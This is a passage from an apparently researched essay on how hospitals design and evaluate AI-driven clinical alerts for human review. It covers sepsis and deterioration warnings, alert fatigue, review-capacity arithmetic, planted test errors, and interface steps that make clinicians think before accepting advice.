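The nurse also relayed the model's output to the doctors by phone. Emergency doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore pop-ups, whereas a call from a person got their attention at once. Nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls easier to take. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided the minutes before a shift change, and opened with a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. A pop-up could in principle do some of this too.

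The arrangement had drawbacks that a pop-up wouldn't have. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation couldn't answer the phone, and one nurse said it could then take an hour or two to get through. Many of the nurses had never worked with the emergency doctors. They were also reluctant to press a point when a doctor disagreed, because the doctor had seen the patient and they hadn't. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the nurse had limited epistemic access and little causal power. She could make sure a doctor considered sepsis, but she was a weak check on a doctor who wrongly ruled it out.

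Some calls achieved nothing. One doctor complained that ordering blood cultures would reliably bring a call an hour later about an infection the doctor had obviously already considered. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call when doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which kept the guided step for cases where it could still affect the patient's care.

It is unclear whether any of this helped patients. Amusa and colleagues state that Duke doubled its compliance with the three-hour sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments that patients should receive within three hours. But the paper they cite, by Sendak and colleagues, reports no outcomes from after Sepsis Watch launched. It does report that before the launch, 50.9% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures in time. Doubling that rate would put it above 100%, so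 Amusa and colleagues may have meant another measure.

Duke planned a before-and-after study rather than a randomised one, partly because the small group of trained nurses would have carried their habits from one group of patients to the other. Even a good result from such a study would be little evidence that the screen itself had helped, because Sepsis Watch also depended on the nurses and their relationships with the emergency doctors. The screen is a web page with four lists, but staff spent about 8,000 hours building and launching the whole system. That is more than four years of work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. In the month before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the doctors.

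### Asking the treating clinician

TREWS sends alerts directly to the treating clinician rather than through a nurse. The clinician responds on a page in the patient's record, which also has sections for the nurse's assessment and for ordering and tracking treatment. Clinicians had evaluated 53% of alerts after one hour, 73% after three hours, and eventually 89%, leaving about 3,500 unanswered. This is still a high response rate. Henry and colleagues note that most comparable systems either get responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts or require dedicated staff.

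TREWS had advantages besides its evaluation page. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, it replaced a much-disliked alert that fired repeatedly for the same patient. One doctor recalled that the old alert "kept telling you to reorder lactate" whenever anyone opened the chart. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while in studies of similar rule-based alerts at other hospitals, fewer than 20% of flagged patients had it. People respond more readily to alerts that are more often right. The developers also attended staff meetings, let clinicians adjust the alert's sensitivity, and won the support of department heads. Several interviewees said they used TREWS because a colleague or department head had recommended it.

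An early alert gives doctors more time to act but less evidence for judging whether the alert is right. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This gave up some early warning, but it meant that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to check. Sepsis Watch flagged high-risk patients without waiting for such a sign, so its nurses had to explain to doctors why they were calling about someone who didn't look septic, and they often couldn't.

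Clinicians dismissed or paused most of the alerts they evaluated, so the 38% figure also shows that they didn't simply accept the software's suggestions. The page listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones, but the interviewees had little time to explore these features. Most relied on the patient in front of them and on their past experience with the tool. One feared that some colleagues would "stop assessing" and let the tool decide.

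The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023), a review of sepsis models that hospitals had put into use, classifies the TREWS mortality study as a comparison of two cohorts with a moderate risk of bias. Patients whose alerts clinicians answered early did better than patients whose alerts they answered late, but neither patients nor hospitals were randomised.

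Many things besides the alert could explain that difference. Doctors answer alerts faster on quiet shifts, when they can also give antibiotics and other care faster. A textbook case of sepsis is quicker to confirm and treat than a puzzling one. Some confounding works in the opposite direction, since doctors also hurry to patients who look close to death. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, which van der Vegt and colleagues consider a strength of the study, but patient records contain little information about how busy the doctor was.

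More fundamentally, the study can't show that a guided page makes clinicians faster than a dashboard would, because both groups of patients had the same alert and evaluation page. It compares fast answers with slow ones, which could show that speed matters in sepsis.

A high response rate doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The Mayo Clinic's "sepsis sniffer", another of the systems in the review, had response rates of 77% to 84%. Its patients more often received the recommended care, but overall mortality didn't change significantly. The tool correctly raised no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis before launch and 80% afterwards, so its users spent more of their effort on false alarms.

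### A coloured dot that nobody has to answer

CONCERN warns that a hospital patient may be about to get worse. Experienced nurses often sense trouble before heart rate or blood pressure changes, and then check the patient more often, write more comments, or hold back a medicine. The model looks for these patterns in the nurses' records rather than relying mainly on abnormal vital signs, as most such tools do. In earlier tests on past data, it detected deterioration 42 hours sooner than a widely used score based on vital signs.

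*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial. On units with the tool, the electronic patient list gained a column with a green, yellow or red dot for each patient, and an asterisk if the colour had changed within the past hour. Double-clicking the dot opened a page showing the reasons for the score and how it had changed over 72 hours. Clinicians had said in design sessions that they didn't want interruptive alarms, so the tool had no pop-ups and didn't require a response. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher outside the project, says in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that clinicians in the trial could click for more information and didn't have to stop and acknowledge alerts.

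The trial covered 74 units in four hospitals and more than 60,000 patients. Researchers randomised whole units, because nurses and doctors who saw the dots for some patients might have changed how they treated the others. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) gives the hazard ratio for death in hospital as 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). This means that at any given point in their stay, patients on units with the tool were about 36% less likely to die. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Together with fewer deaths, the extra transfers suggest that staff acted sooner.

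One of the trial's main results, a shorter average stay, is smaller than first reported. Columbia announced a reduction of more than half a day, and Amusa and colleagues give 11.2%. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected figure of 4% (ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99). That is roughly six hours off a six-day stay, about the length the trial's planners expected.

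If the mortality result holds, it is evidence that people will act on an AI's output without being required to. Every step they took in response to the output was voluntary, and patients still did better. The trial doesn't show that requiring a response would have worked less well, because none of its units required one.

The dot also differs from a typical dashboard in its placement, which may explain much of its success. It appears in a list that nurses and doctors already use to find their patients, so they see the warning without having to remember to open a separate screen or stop their work. Because they can hardly avoid seeing it, "passive" is a poor description of the display. In the STORM trial, by contrast, staff had to go to a dashboard built for one purpose.

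The software logs each time someone opens the detailed page, but it doesn't record when a doctor sees a yellow dot and goes straight to the bedside, so we can't tell how many dots people noticed. This would make it hard to prove that oversight took place, even if the patients benefit.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the dot, because units with the tool had half-hour training sessions, posters, pocket cards, and "champions" who supported their colleagues throughout. Penda's experience with coaching suggests that these may have made a difference. The warning also conveyed unusual information. CONCERN alerts the doctor that the nurse is worried, whereas a score based on vital signs repeats to the nurse what she has just typed in. The same dot might do nothing with a different model. Gleason points out that the model also depends on when nurses write things down, which varies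 between units and slips on the busiest shifts.

A fall of 36% is very large for a display consisting of a column of dots, and other trials give little reason to expect it. Yin and colleagues combined the randomised trials of warning systems outside intensive care. For systems with predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. They excluded CONCERN from this calculation because its units included intensive care.

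One trial in their review, CoMET, shows how staff can undo a randomisation. It compared beds with a risk display switched on to beds with it off, but clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display. Patients in those beds therefore had worse odds from the start, regardless of the display's effect.

### The same column with less to act on

Duke's readmission score looks almost exactly like CONCERN. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a column in the electronic patient list that shows each patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital in red, yellow or green. The model updates the score every four hours. Doctors on the general medicine wards were expected to discuss every red patient with a case manager, who arranges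 care after discharge. They could then book an early follow-up visit, ask a pharmacist to check the patient's medicines, refer the patient for more intensive support, or arrange a phone call within 48 hours of discharge.

Between 10% and 12% of patients at Duke's three hospitals came back within 30 days, and this rate stayed level throughout 2018 and 2019. The tool had started in November 2017, so the figures don't cover any period without it, and there was no control group. The figures therefore can't show that the score failed, but there is no sign in them of a change like the one CONCERN's trial found with nearly the same display.

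The difference probably lies in what staff could do about a red mark. A patient who is getting worse on a ward needs a doctor immediately, and the hospital can provide one. But a readmission may depend on whether the patient has a carer at home, can afford the medicines or understands the instructions. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that only 27% of readmissions are preventable. At Duke, between 22 and 25 of every 100 high-risk patients were readmitted. If the estimate holds for them, about six of the 100 had a preventable readmission, so even if staff helped perfectly, they would have to help about 16 patients to prevent one readmission.

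Doctors and case managers estimated that they could do preventive work for 25% of all discharges, so the team set the red threshold to pick out the 25% of patients at highest risk. Amusa and colleagues claim that staff could help only about a quarter of flagged patients, but the original paper doesn't support this, because the team used the 25% to set the size of the flagged list. The paper's records of the preventive work that red patients then received cover only general medicine.

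Basing a worklist's length on staff capacity is sensible, because staff who can't finish a list have to choose whom to skip. But Duke's software used fixed cut-offs, with red beginning at a score of 21, so an influx of sicker patients would have lengthened the list while the number of case managers stayed the same. To catch this, a working group of doctors, case managers and statisticians checked the spread of scores every quarter, and the cut-offs remained suitable over the two years.

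## How many prompts can a person handle before review stops working?

Duke's readmission team set the length of its list by how much time staff had. A few years earlier, nurses at two Duke hospitals had received far more alerts than they could use. The alerts warned that a patient might be getting worse, based on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Bedoya, Clement and colleagues (2019), in *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert*, compared about 42,000 patients from the year before the alerts with about 43,000 from a year with them. The alerts fired 175,357 times that year, or roughly 480 times a day.

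Few of these alerts preceded a serious event. The patient died or moved to intensive care within 12 hours of 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital. An alert that helped a nurse prevent such an event would count as a false alarm here, but that can't have happened often. Bedoya and colleagues describe the score as "generally ignored by frontline nursing staff", and Amusa and colleagues report that 86% of alerts were ignored and that some patients set off more than 100 a day. Deaths and transfers to intensive care didn't clearly change at either hospital. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, later acknowledged that the alerts had caused significant alarm fatigue.

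It would be unfair to call the nurses careless. If they ignored 86% of the alerts, they still responded to about 67 a day.

### Why one alert got answers

COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego's emergency departments, produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Boussina and colleagues report that nurses left only 5.9% unanswered, and that this share barely changed over five months. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose to notify the doctor immediately.

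The low volume probably comes from limits on when the alert can appear. It needs an open chart, stops appearing after someone answers it, and doesn't fire once staff have begun the standard sepsis treatment. A cautious threshold doesn't explain the low volume. The two departments treated about 240 patients with sepsis a month, and a model that catches 80% of them and is right in 20.1% of its alerts should produce around 960 alerts a month, four times the real number.

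That last condition removes alerts that are correct but useless, which can be common. Mirugwe reports that the Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in 53% when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In many of the cases it identified, doctors already suspected an infection.

The contrast with Duke suggests that alert volume matters, but COMPOSER's alerts were also right more often, and nurses in San Diego had helped to refine them. Frequent responses to the alert also don't prove that it saved lives. Boussina and colleagues estimate that sepsis mortality was 9.5% with the alert and would have been 11.4% without it, a difference of 22 deaths over five months. If one alert in five was correct, the alerts reached only about 225 patients with sepsis in that time, and about 26 of them would have died at the expected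 rate. It is hard to believe that the alert prevented 22 of those 26 deaths. The live alerts may have been right much more often than one time in five, or the flagged patients may have been sicker than average. But this was a before-and-after study, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

Software can also raise alerts that staff would have filtered out themselves. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examines an updated version of Duke's score, notes that staff who use paper charts often disregard alerts they consider pointless. An electronic record raises all of these alerts automatically. The paper contrasts this with Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in the United States, where an algorithm produced 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day and specially trained nurses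 reviewed them remotely. Mortality fell among the patients the algorithm flagged, but the hospitals introduced the algorithm and the extra nurses together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### What wears people out

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. People may get too many alerts at once to sort the good from the bad (overload), or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen for months (desensitisation). The remedy for overload is to show fewer alerts, while the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

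Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied alert fatigue in the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records held almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

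Overload fitted the data better. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate would be 14% and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than with three.

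This compares different clinicians, so it doesn't prove that the same clinician would accept fewer reminders if the software sent more. Perhaps only about 0.6 reminders per visit were worth accepting, however many appeared. Either explanation is a reason against adding another reminder.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients or visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, though yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a given afternoon. They also followed six newly launched reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. However, they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to one alert, an invitation to recruit patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether clinicians become desensitised may therefore depend on the alert.

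Repeated alerts look like the easiest to cut, since they made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings that a typical clinician received. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described how little thought repeated alerts get. Some said they skimmed past alerts, and some recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading the rest. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". A few felt that even alerts they dismissed quickly had given them a useful nudge, but a log records the same click whether or not the alert helped.

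### A pop-up, a sidebar or a red outline

One way to reduce interruptions is to keep the message but stop it from blocking the screen. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compared both versions of an alert recommending a heart failure drug. One popped up in a box when the clinician began to order tests. The other was a link, in a checklist at the side of the screen, that opened the same box. Twelve hospital clinicians tried both in random order in a laboratory, thinking aloud as they worked.

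The participants found the pop-up annoying and the link easy to miss. Seven of the 12 didn't notice the link quickly, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up version, so knowing that such an alert existed didn't help them much.

People's preferences partly reflected their jobs. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the link. A first-year resident who worked from a task list found the pop-up useful because it would put the drug on that list. Another resident suggested showing the link all day and adding a pop-up only if nobody had reviewed the checklist by evening. That seems sensible for a drug that can wait until evening, but not for sepsis. The study was too small to show which version leads to better prescribing and wasn't designed to do so.

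An unobtrusive signal can work when people don't have to look for it. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, studied a Boston emergency department that put a red outline around the checkbox of any test or drug that staff had already ordered during the visit. Clinicians saw the outline where they were about to click, before they made a choice, and didn't have to respond to it.

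After adjustment for patients and crowding, accidental duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans. The raw counts fell less, by 39% and 18%, so the size of the effect depends partly on the statistical model. Drug duplicates didn't change significantly, but there were only 225 the year before, compared with 4,485 for laboratory tests. Like CONCERN's coloured dot, the outline appeared on a screen that staff were already using.

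Collecting alerts in one place, as a dashboard does, creates a different problem. Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues (2016), in *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription*, asked 22 doctors and medical students in Geneva to prescribe for invented patients. One layout placed each alert beside whatever had triggered it, and the other put all the alerts in a table at the bottom of the screen. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

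With the table, people finished a case in 117 seconds on average instead of 146, and their eyes jumped between prescriptions and alerts less often. They also opened fewer alerts (4.4 against 7.1) and rejected more. The number of prescriptions they corrected didn't differ significantly, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Nobody checked whether the prescriptions were right, so we can't tell whether the faster reviews were as accurate. Participants were less satisfied with the table.

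### A near hard stop

At the other extreme, software can block the user from proceeding. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Taking both makes patients much more likely to bleed.

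The trial randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to an alert group or a control group. If someone in the alert group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system couldn't process the order. The alert was a "nearly" hard stop because the clinician could get past it by stopping the first drug, phoning the pharmacy, or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the software recorded when the window would have appeared, and pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had before.

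The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of 194 alerts in the alert group and 13.5% of 148 silent alerts in the control group. Strom and Schinnar say that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The probability of a reorder was about half as high, at 43% in the alert group and 86.5% in the control group, which is still a large effect for a pop-up. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

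Before the trial, the hospitals' ethics board doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert. It later ended the trial early because the alert had interfered with four patients' treatment. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Reviewers found no infection or clot caused by the delays. But the alert group's alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a treatment problem.

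The researchers didn't count the bleeds the alert prevented, so they couldn't establish whether it did more good than harm. They also measured success by how often doctors obeyed the alert, so a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed counted as a success. Any system that judges alerts this way can have the same flaw.

### The arithmetic of review

How many alerts a team should get depends on how often they are right and how long a proper check takes. The first of these is the positive predictive value:

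Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts

How many prompts a person can handle depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of real problems it flags), its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone) and how common the problem is, which has a surprisingly strong effect.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 cases a day, 20 of which have a real problem. A proper review takes five minutes, and staff have four hours for reviews, enough for 48. For now, this example assumes that a reviewer recognises every real problem.

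With a loose threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 real problems, along with 98 of the 980 harmless cases. That makes 114 alerts with a positive predictive value of 14%. Staff can review only 48 of these alerts, and if they choose them at random, they find about seven real problems.

A strict threshold, with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, flags 12 real problems and about 20 harmless cases. Staff can review all 32 alerts in under three hours, so the hospital finds 12 problems instead of seven, even though the model misses eight instead of four.

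| Way of working | What staff review in four hours | Real problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, random order | 48 of 114 alerts | About 7 |
| Strict threshold | All 32 alerts | 12 |
| Every case | 1,000 cases, 14 seconds each | 20 at most, probably far fewer |
| List ranked by risk | The top 48 cases | 12 to 16, if someone opens it |

Checking every case would beat the strict threshold only if staff could recognise more than 60% of the problems while spending 14 seconds on each case. The ranked list looks best, because its top 32 cases are the ones the strict threshold would flag, and staff have time for 16 more. If those 16 contain one real problem, for a total of 13 a day, staff have to open the list on at least 12 days out of 13 to find as many problems as they would with the strict alert, which always reaches them. If they skip the dashboard more often than that because they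 are busy, the strict alert catches more problems.

A fuller account includes what reviewers miss and what review costs:

Net harm averted = cases × error rate × coverage × detection rate × harm per error − cost of time − cost of wrong overrides

In the invented hospital, coverage is 60% with the strict threshold and about 34% with the loose one. A wrong override is a change to something that was right, like withholding a drug the patient needed. The formula assumes staff can fix what they find.

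It is hard to tell how much time decision support tools take. *Workload and workflow implications associated with the use of electronic clinical decision support tools* (Fletcher, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 87 studies from general practice and found that most reported how long clinicians felt a tool took, rather than timing it. In one study, about half of the staff said a tool slowed their clinic down, but informal timings at one site found no significant delay.

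Low measured times can also be a bad sign. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a health system whose inpatient pop-ups fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time in total, or about five seconds each. A five-minute review of each one would have taken more than 4,400 hours.

### When the answer changes

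The invented hospital could hire more people to review all 114 alerts from the loose threshold, which would take nine and a half hours a day. If reviewers recognise 90% of real problems with either threshold, they would find about 14 with the loose one and 11 with the strict one. But research on alert fatigue suggests that reviewers might miss more real problems as false alarms increase. If they recognise less than about 68% of the real problems on the longer list, the hospital would find fewer than with the strict threshold, while spending more than three times as many hours on review.

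If detection holds at 90%, each additional problem found takes nearly two hours of review. That time is well spent on sepsis. It would be far too much for a duplicate blood test, which Horng and colleagues estimate takes 30 seconds to cancel, so a red outline is about as much oversight as that error needs.

Wrong overrides, by contrast, favor the strict threshold. If staff act needlessly on 5% of false alerts, the loose threshold leads to about five unnecessary treatments a day and the strict one to about one. Evaluations often leave out this harm. Boussina and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they didn't examine how COMPOSER's alerts affected patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

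Committees that approve alerts tend to think mainly about missed cases. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including doctors who receive pop-ups and staff who decide on them. One committee member said the balance tilted heavily towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another said that colleagues feared a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor. A member of the technical staff considered an alert really good if people accepted it 20% of the time. About 5% of the people approached took part, so the most frustrated may be overrepresented. Still, committees have an understandable reason to favour more alerts, since they may have to answer for a missed case, while each extra pop-up takes a few seconds from people who aren't at the meeting.

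Each new alert can also look reasonable by itself because it adds only 30 seconds to a shift, but all the alerts draw on the same reviewer's attention. A hospital would do better to limit the total number of alerts for each role, as Duke did for its Sepsis Watch nurse, and weigh each new alert against the existing ones. Penda faced a similar choice when it relaxed AI Consult's threshold for gaps in patients' histories.

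Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the patients change. If real problems in the invented hospital tripled to 60 a day, the strict threshold would produce 55 alerts, more than staff could review, although two-thirds of them would be true. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. The model may have become less accurate with unfamiliar patients, but the paper notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Pausing the alerts ended the overload, but it also removed the warnings while many patients were very ill. Raising the threshold or ranking the alerts would have kept some of the warnings.

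### When errors are rare

Suppose instead that the hospital's problem becomes rarer, with 1 real case in every 1,000 rather than 20. The strict threshold still flags about 20 harmless cases a day, but it now catches a real one only three days out of five. Its positive predictive value falls from 38% to 3%, although the model is as good as before. If the threshold is set to detect 90% of real cases, the time staff spend on review for each problem they find rises from about 15 minutes to more than three hours.

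The detection rate is unlikely to stay at 90%. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed about 30%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there". They are still right most of the time, but they miss more of the rare cases that the search is meant to find.

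People reviewing AI output have a similar incentive to people searching a picture, although the tasks differ and a nurse who can examine the patient has more to go on. Someone who approves every output of a system that errs once in 200 times is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the errors. As the AI improves, it becomes harder to tell this person from a careful reviewer. The same problem arises when people approve long runs of requests from AI agents.

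One answer is for a hospital or company to slip outputs with known mistakes into a reviewer's queue. Airports have long done something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether they caught them.

If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day and one is wrong, planting five errors a day takes up about 2% of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors planted over 20 working days, the detection rate is about 80%, give or take eight percentage points. This rate can't be calculated from real errors, because nobody knows how many the reviewer missed.

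Planted errors may also improve detection by making errors less rare. In this example, they raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.5% to about 3%. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. Feedback seems important, so a manager who grades people on planted errors without telling them what they missed may lose much of the benefit.

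The estimate depends on the quality of the planted errors. If someone makes them by swapping a digit in a dose, reviewers will get better at spotting swapped digits, and the score will be a poor measure of whether they would catch a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Real errors from past cases work better, provided that reviewers haven't seen them before.

The software also has to withdraw a planted error as soon as the reviewer approves it, before anyone acts on it. This is fairly easy with a queue of documents but much harder on a hospital ward, where a false sepsis alert could pull a nurse away from a sick patient. Hospitals could use old cases in a separate practice queue, but reviewers would then know they were being tested.

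Planted errors on a dashboard test whether staff open it as well as whether they spot the errors. If staff report only 40 of 100 planted errors, they may have overlooked the other 60 or not opened the dashboard while those were displayed. The hospital needs a record of when staff opened the dashboard to know whether to change what it shows or how it reaches them.

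## Do people check AI advice better when the interface makes them do some of the work?

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches. To help reviewers catch more, some designers leave part of the reasoning to them. The software might delay its advice, ask for the reviewer's own answer first, or ask a question about the case. These techniques, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce blind acceptance, but the evidence suggests they help mainly when the reviewer has some way to tell that the advice is wrong.

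The idea of making people stop and check their work is older than AI. Pilots adopted checklists in the 1930s because even experienced crews forgot routine steps. In 2003, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed similar safeguards for medicine, where doctors can settle on the first diagnosis that fits and stop looking. A doctor might take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out a dangerous alternative before committing to a plan.

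Results in medicine have been mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one experiment in which a checklist improved medical students' decisions on practice cases, and another in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors. Training works only if doctors remember the technique when they need it, whereas an interface can prompt them to use it at each decision.

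### An experiment with plates of food

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In those cases it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate, so participants could spot the mistake by looking at the photo.

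Some people worked without AI, and others saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The three forcing versions gave the same advice and explanation, but only after participants clicked a button, chose their own answer, or waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
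|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (rough estimate from the other two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People who were shown wrong advice right away did no better than someone picking at random, who would have been right about 10% of the time. The forcing steps more than tripled their success rate, and the share who followed the wrong advice fell from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better on the same questions.

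The forcing steps made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions, apparently because people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The steps raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seem to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. These effects cancel out when the AI errs about one time in five. If it erred one time in 20 and people behaved the same way, the steps would lower overall accuracy by about four points. Even then, they would be worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is plausible where accepting bad advice could kill a patient and rejecting good advice would only delay a test.

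Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing steps, so their experiment doesn't show whether waiting, asking or answering first works best.

Participants' ratings of the forcing versions were less negative than later papers suggest. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say the experiment showed that people often found the most effective steps frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Participants did rate the forcing versions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task harder. Their trust in the system and their wish to use it often were rated only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and liked least. This correlation may partly reflect people's tendency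 to follow an AI they trust.

Professionals may also tolerate more friction than online volunteers, one researcher suggests in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM).

People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised success at finding the ingredient to replace from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Success on the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half but only from 3% to 6% in the lower, and the lower half's gain could be due to chance.

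Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps could widen the gap between people who like thinking hard and people who don't. That is possible, but a clear gain in one half of the participants and an unclear gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ. The participants who enjoy thinking were the ones who liked the forcing steps less than immediate advice. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't when they used AI advice on loan applications, so it would be premature to choose reviewers by personality.

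### When thinking harder isn't enough

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. Three steps that forced participants to do some of the work failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

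This may be because participants could see the food that the simulated AI had overlooked, whereas nobody can see in advance whether a patient will become violent. Someone who stops to think about a patient's risk has little new information to consider, and may just come up with reasons to agree with the AI.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and calling the police for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag rather than a recommendation, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

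An interface can give people part of the work without adding a step by flagging a risk, such as violence, and leaving them to decide what to do. The drawback is that a flag may also influence them less than a recommendation would when the AI is right.

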